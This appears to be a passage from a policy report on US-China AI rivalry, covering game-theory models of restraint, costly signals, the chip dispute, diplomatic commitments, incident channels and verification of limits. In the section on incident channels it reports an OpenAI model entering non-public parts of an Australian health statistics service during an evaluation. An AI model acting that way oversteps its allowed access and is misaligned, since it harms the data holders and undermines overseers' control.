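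In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait. Restraint can then hold even when c is 10, provided that slower development yields a higher payoff in the meantime. If that payoff is 2 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone, for example, restraint is an equilibrium as long as AGI has less than about a 17% chance of arriving in any round. The model keeps that chance constant, but if it rose as the technology improved, restraint would become harder to sustain just as it became more important. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend), could work in the other direction by creating conditions for cooperation.

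A government might also be able to reduce the harm from being wrong. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter hostile uses of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If this reduced the harm from exploited trust from 80 to 40, the original threshold for reassurance would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. Booth and Wheeler's choice between deterrence and reassurance leaves out this kind of preparation, but their point about shields applies to it, since a rival may think strong defences are meant to support an attack.

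### Making reassurance believable

Reassurance does little good if the rival does not believe it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the state bears the burden and whether its later conduct affects that burden. They add foreclosure guarantees, which would make the feared action extremely difficult or impossible.

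| Mechanism | How it works | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state pays later, but only if it breaks its promise. | Vowing in public to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | The state pays now, whatever it does later. | Spending researchers' time on making models follow a published specification |
| Instalment costs | The state goes on paying, whatever it does later. | Continuing to fund that research for years |
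| Reducible costs | The state pays now and recovers the cost by keeping its promise. | Housing AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them |
| Foreclosure guarantees | The state gives up the ability to break its promise. | Ensuring that all its AI systems refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty |

Patell and Guest identify two problems with the costly signals. One, the power-shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may be too small to restrain it once AI has made it far stronger. Other governments would be less able to punish a broken promise, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Losing the chips held abroad would be a more concrete penalty, and the United States could keep using them remotely in the meantime. But a country made enormously rich by AI might not mind the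 loss, or might take the chips back by force.

Signals that rely on sunk or instalment costs normally work because an aggressor would not think them worth the expense. They fail here because a state that expects to dominate its rivals has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack before it achieves dominance, so it will accept the same costs and wait. This also weakens the inspection example, since a hostile state might accept inspectors to buy time. Research on making models follow rules has the further weakness as a signal that developers want it anyway.

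The type-shift problem is the possibility that a state's intentions change after it has sent an honest signal. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival should hold off from preventive war only if the chance that the restrained state later turns aggressive is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If the harm is 20 for war and 100 for domination, the limit is 20%. A rival that put the chance at 25% would attack even if it fully believed the signal.

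A foreclosure guarantee would solve both problems, but developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A system that did refuse might still help to build a successor that did not, or contribute to ordinary research that led to new weapons. Other governments would also have to confirm that the known systems refused and that there were no secret ones. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that missiles and warheads have signatures inspectors can detect, whereas it is much harder to count algorithms or discover everything one can do.

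Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a world in which rivals have doubts. A foreign government may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. If that government gave the first step a 50% chance, and each later step a 50% chance if the earlier ones happened, it would put the chance of being dominated at 12.5%, already below the 20% limit. Several imperfect signals together might be enough to keep the estimate there. But some signals could backfire. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret AI-derived weapons, for example, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

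### Has the chip dispute become a security paradox?

The United States and China have raised tension over chips. This is a security paradox only if both also wanted nothing but security and ended up with less of it, which is much harder to show.

China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls of October 2022. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan aimed to replace foreign technology in a range of industries. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The increases fit a spiral, because the later rounds followed American action first against Huawei and then against Chinese chipmaking as a whole. But the first round came before either, and a government that only wanted a world-class chip industry would probably also have spent more as the industry grew.

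The rare-earth controls of October 2025 are stronger evidence of retaliation. Rare earths are metals used to make chips and other parts of AI systems. Sullivan calls the controls "extreme", though he is not a neutral judge, since he worked in office to preserve the American lead in AI. China announced them ten days after Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and like American controls, they covered some goods made abroad. They also gave Beijing something to bargain with when Trump and Xi met at the end of the month. After the meeting, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. A frightened government might also have made this bargain, but its speed suggests that Beijing wanted leverage at least as much as protection.

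In December 2025 Trump relaxed American export controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip but no longer the company's best. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The arrangement infuriated China hawks, who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power. Their anger is some evidence that the concession was real, because a government determined to hold China back would have been less likely to make it. But Washington was also earning money from the sales, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would damage the American technology industry. A government with purely commercial aims might have done the same, so Beijing could not learn much from the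 decision about America's strategic intentions.

The opening had ended by 17 November 2026, when Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that this cast doubt on a licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing. Washington had issued new export rules the day before, although Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that the shipments had American approval. Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026) reports that Beijing had also been accepting fewer and fewer deliveries, though Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in its latest quarter.

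If American restrictions were the only reason for China's self-sufficiency drive, relaxing them should have made Beijing more open to Chinese purchases of the H200. Its reluctance counts against the simplest version of a spiral. Beijing may still be acting out of fear, because a government that had already lost its supply once would hesitate to depend on it again. But a government that wanted to protect its own chipmakers from foreign competition would also reject the H200.

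The effect on security is also uncertain. Nvidia has lost sales and Washington has lost some leverage, but neither loss necessarily makes the United States less safe. China has less access to advanced chips now, but a successful domestic industry would leave it less exposed to an embargo later. The record supports a cycle of retaliation better than a security paradox. If China returned to American chips once Washington offered a supply that it could not easily cut off, that would be stronger evidence that fear drives China's policy. The H200 licences were not such an offer, because Washington could withdraw them.

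## Can the AI rivalry be escaped, managed or only endured?

Officials often have to act before they know what a rival wants. Booth and Wheeler argue that officials then rely on their beliefs about how the world works, and divide these beliefs into three logics. Under fatalist logic, states can never escape security competition. Under mitigator logic, they can reduce it for a time but not end it. Under transcender logic, societies can build relations that security competition no longer governs.

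In the Bayesian example, an official's logic would affect both the starting probability that the rival was hostile and how the official interpreted its later actions. A fatalist who saw a rival accept inspectors would think first about how it might cheat. Booth and Wheeler did not apply the logics to AI, so the classification of AI proposals below is this report's own.

### Fatalist logic and the case for winning

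Fatalists believe that human nature and the absence of any authority above states make conflict permanent. They think a sensible government mistrusts everyone, builds up its power and takes whatever advantage it prudently can. It may cooperate, but only while that serves its immediate interests.

Booth and Wheeler's model of this outlook is offensive realism, the theory that the American political scientist John Mearsheimer set out in 2001. It holds that great powers fear each other and that each aims to be the only one left, because that is the safest position. Mearsheimer calls the situation "genuinely tragic" because even states that want only safety have to act aggressively. If he is right, the dilemma of interpretation matters much less, since a frightened rival and an ambitious one will do much the same things.

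A decisive strategic advantage would give one country the position that Mearsheimer says great powers seek. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead in the race to superintelligence. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. As Rendall and colleagues explain, he also thought that a healthy lead would make the technology safer, because the leading country could give up part of it to spend longer making its systems do what their makers intend. That country could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

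Aschenbrenner's plan is still fatalist even though it ends in cooperation, because the cooperation starts only after one side has won, and the winner sets the terms.

Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of the plan. To the dangers of preventive attack and tyranny at home that Katzke and Futerman raised, they add that Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules, or disarm it with tolerable losses. Washington would also have to be willing to slow down, and the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Even a more cautious government would have to know how large its lead was before giving any of it up. If officials could not tell whether they were three months ahead or twelve, they would probably act as if they were only three months ahead.

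Booth and Wheeler accept that offensive realism may provide some security in the short term, especially for the most powerful. Their main objection is that fatalism is self-fulfilling, because governments that expect endless competition keep producing it, with ever more dangerous weapons. Fatalists may still be right about a particular rival, but they cannot treat its hostility as independent evidence for their view if their own policy helped cause it.

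### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed instead that a state trying to dominate the others through superintelligence should expect them to sabotage its project, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking its data centres. Each state would then hold back for fear of sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

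The proposal assumes as much distrust as Mearsheimer does, but it aims for stability rather than the victory Aschenbrenner seeks. It is still closer to fatalist logic, because each side holds back only because it expects to be punished. If one side could protect or hide its data centres, it would have no other reason for restraint.

Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. They think a government might take that risk if a rival's leading systems were clearly in an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, but by then there might be little time left. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the proposal as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

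Sabotage also depends on solving the dilemma of interpretation. Each government would have to distinguish the other's bid for dominance from ordinary commercial development, and a mistake could start the war that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

### Mitigator logic

Mitigators accept that no authority stands above states but deny that this has to mean chaos and violence. Many study security regimes, which Jervis defined in 1982 as the principles, rules and norms that allow states to restrain themselves in the belief that others will reciprocate. Jervis held that a regime must involve more than short-run self-interest, so mutual threats of sabotage would not qualify. The English School, which sees states as forming a society, emphasises international law, moderate diplomacy and openness about military forces.

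In the 1980s some mitigators argued for "common security", the idea that adversaries should seek security with each other instead of against each other. This requires security dilemma sensibility. Gorbachev put it into practice in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. An army needs such units to invade, and Western governments could watch them leave. It is hard to think of an equivalent in AI, because the same chips and models serve the economy, defence and attack.

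Regimes do not necessarily last. Booth and Wheeler borrow Jervis's warning that regimes contain "the seeds of their own destruction" when each member cares only about its own security, because a member may leave once its calculations change. Nuclear arms control offers a recent example. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up had obstructed efforts to extend it.

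### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

American and Chinese leaders have made four announcements about AI since 2024, and some of the most striking commitments come from one side only.

| Meeting | What the two governments announced | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. | Nothing further |
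| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI. | Nothing further |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue will continue in November, and a new channel will carry messages about AI incidents. | China: AI must stay under human control. |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No details of how an understanding on military AI would work | United States: humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. |

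The 2024 nuclear statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). It followed a bad start at talks in Geneva earlier that year, where the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Neither side probably gave up much by making the statement, so it is weak evidence of their motives. It still has some substance, because the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated nuclear retaliation, and Rendall and colleagues think automation could tempt a weaker state that was losing ground. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* treats nuclear use as probably the only military matter where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of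 AI. Perry World House is more hopeful and sees the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons as a promising place to begin.

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, but details were still scant as the September summit approached. Former American diplomat Jay Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts had turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes. The first session took place in September, within the regular trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussing AI safety alongside chips and tariffs could revive the dispute from Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment warns Washington against trading one for the other.

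The September agreement on the dialogue and incident channel is the firmest of the 2026 commitments, since the White House account matches Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. On 17 November the governments had not announced a date for that month's exchange. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but by early December neither government appears to have announced that the exchange had taken place or that the channel was working.

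The account of the Shenzhen commitment comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first, broader version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

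In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions that Monday. A mitigator would expect cooperation and competition to continue together, so the restrictions do not show that the diplomacy was insincere, though Beijing has to interpret both.

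### What could an incident channel do?

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a model did this to a Chinese military network, Beijing would have to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. American and Chinese security experts warn that governments might have only minutes to decide, as reported in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). An incident channel would help with this dilemma of interpretation by letting the other government explain itself quickly.

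Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge the September agreement by this modest standard. Lonergan classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and helps them communicate, so that they are less likely to escalate by accident. It is not arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. Both governments have a reason to want such a measure, since both worry about AI's effect on decisions about nuclear weapons.

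Communication can still fail. Swaine's *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A message sent through the channel could likewise be disbelieved, or it could go unanswered. Washington and Beijing have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and agreed on a defence link in 2008, but China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

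More routine contact might help. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries can sustain talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The November exchange was an early test of whether meetings would be regular, and the lack of any announcement is not encouraging.

### Why are limits hard to verify?

Any binding limit on AI would need a way to catch cheating, but as Sullivan noted, inspectors cannot easily count algorithms. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, finds a warning in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, the Americans wanted at least seven, and they never agreed on a number. That summer the two sides settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect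 from outside the other's territory, but allowed underground testing to continue.

A treaty might limit compute, since large data centres are the part of AI that outsiders can most easily see. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If a treaty banned training runs that used more than 100,000 chips, and algorithmic progress halved the number of chips needed each year, a developer could do the same work with about 3,100 chips after five years. Inspectors would have to search for much smaller sites, or the limit would have to fall every year.

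American critics also disagree about what China wants from a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because a general slowdown would help it catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks China will refuse meaningful limits for as long as it hopes to catch up and does not fear reprisals for cheating. These views are compatible if China would accept only a treaty it could evade. Chinese support for arms control in general would then be a weak signal that it intends to comply, and acceptance of intrusive inspection would be a much stronger one.

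With its claim about cheating, NIPP settles the dilemma of interpretation in advance. It compares China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles but gives Beijing no way to prove the comparison wrong. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is more flexible, arguing that Washington should talk to Beijing and develop voluntary norms but refuse binding commitments. That would keep the benefits of an incident channel while leaving the race unchanged.

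### Transcender logic

Transcenders believe that history produced the present system and that people can build another, though inherited structures make this very difficult. Some want a world government, while others are anarchists who want to decentralise power. Each school tends to blame insecurity on a single cause, such as capitalism or patriarchy. Booth and Wheeler regard the security community as the most successful transcender idea. Karl Deutsch, who developed it in 1957, defined it as a group of people who share a sense of community and have institutions strong enough to give them "dependable expectations" that they will settle their disputes peacefully.

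Western Europe is Booth and Wheeler's example. From the late 1940s, countries that had fought each other for centuries built ties between their societies as well as their governments, until they no longer planned for war with one another. States in such a relationship no longer doubt the purpose of each other's weapons. According to Perry World House, President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal, and presented this as a way to strengthen the security of other European states. Japan would not believe China if it said that its own build-up strengthened Japan's security.

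The most ambitious AI proposals would replace national competition with international control. Rendall and colleagues cite proposals for a worldwide moratorium, an international agency and a global convention. Other proposals would put advanced AI research under an international monopoly, modelled on the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was in place.

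Most of these radical schemes would still be mitigation by Booth and Wheeler's standard. If the United States and China signed a convention while each continued to prepare for the other to break it, they would have a security regime. A monopoly would go further by removing the rival national programmes, but each country might still fear that the other would seize the shared laboratory or run a secret one. The two countries will have escaped the rivalry only when they stop thinking of each other as possible enemies in war, and a treaty cannot bring that about by itself.

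A treaty might start the process. In 1951, only six years after the war, France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel, the basic materials of war, under a common authority. Joint control of compute could have a similar purpose. But West Germany had been defeated and disarmed, and all six countries relied on American protection against the Soviet Union. Booth and Wheeler also describe European politics as life under "capitalism and liberal democracy", which the United States and China do not share. Above all, Europe had decades, whereas Aschenbrenner and others expect superintelligence much sooner.

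Some evidence suggests that the AI rivalry is a product of recent history. China-US Focus reports that researchers from both countries regularly met at the same conferences during the early years of deep learning, and that their companies collaborated as well as competed. This shows that the relationship can change, but professional contact is far from a security community. Xiao proposes transparent and predictable competition, which is a mitigator's goal, although the call to "move beyond the security dilemma" by rebuilding trust sounds like transcender logic.

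### Can anyone guarantee the future?

Booth and Wheeler fall between the mitigators who work on common security and the transcenders who hope to build security communities through gradual reform. They want governments to use cooperation to build trust, and think that bargains based only on self-interest will eventually break down. The Center for American Progress, by contrast, says AI talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Self-interest is probably enough to sustain an incident channel, since neither side gains from mistaking an accident for an attack. It is less likely to sustain limits that neither side can verify.

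Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing ways to keep AI under control, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its own system. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union for the same reason during the Cold War, about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Offering to share safety research might also signal a wish to avoid a race.

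A fatalist would reply that none of this binds future leaders. Gorbachev may have been sincere, but he could not commit his successors, and a Russian government later invaded Ukraine. Washington would face the same problem with whoever follows Xi.

Booth and Wheeler concede that even a security community offers no guarantees, because some uncertainty remains. But the fatalist's policy does not remove uncertainty either. A country that won the race to superintelligence would still have to worry about what its future leaders would do with that power and whether they could control the system that gave it to them.
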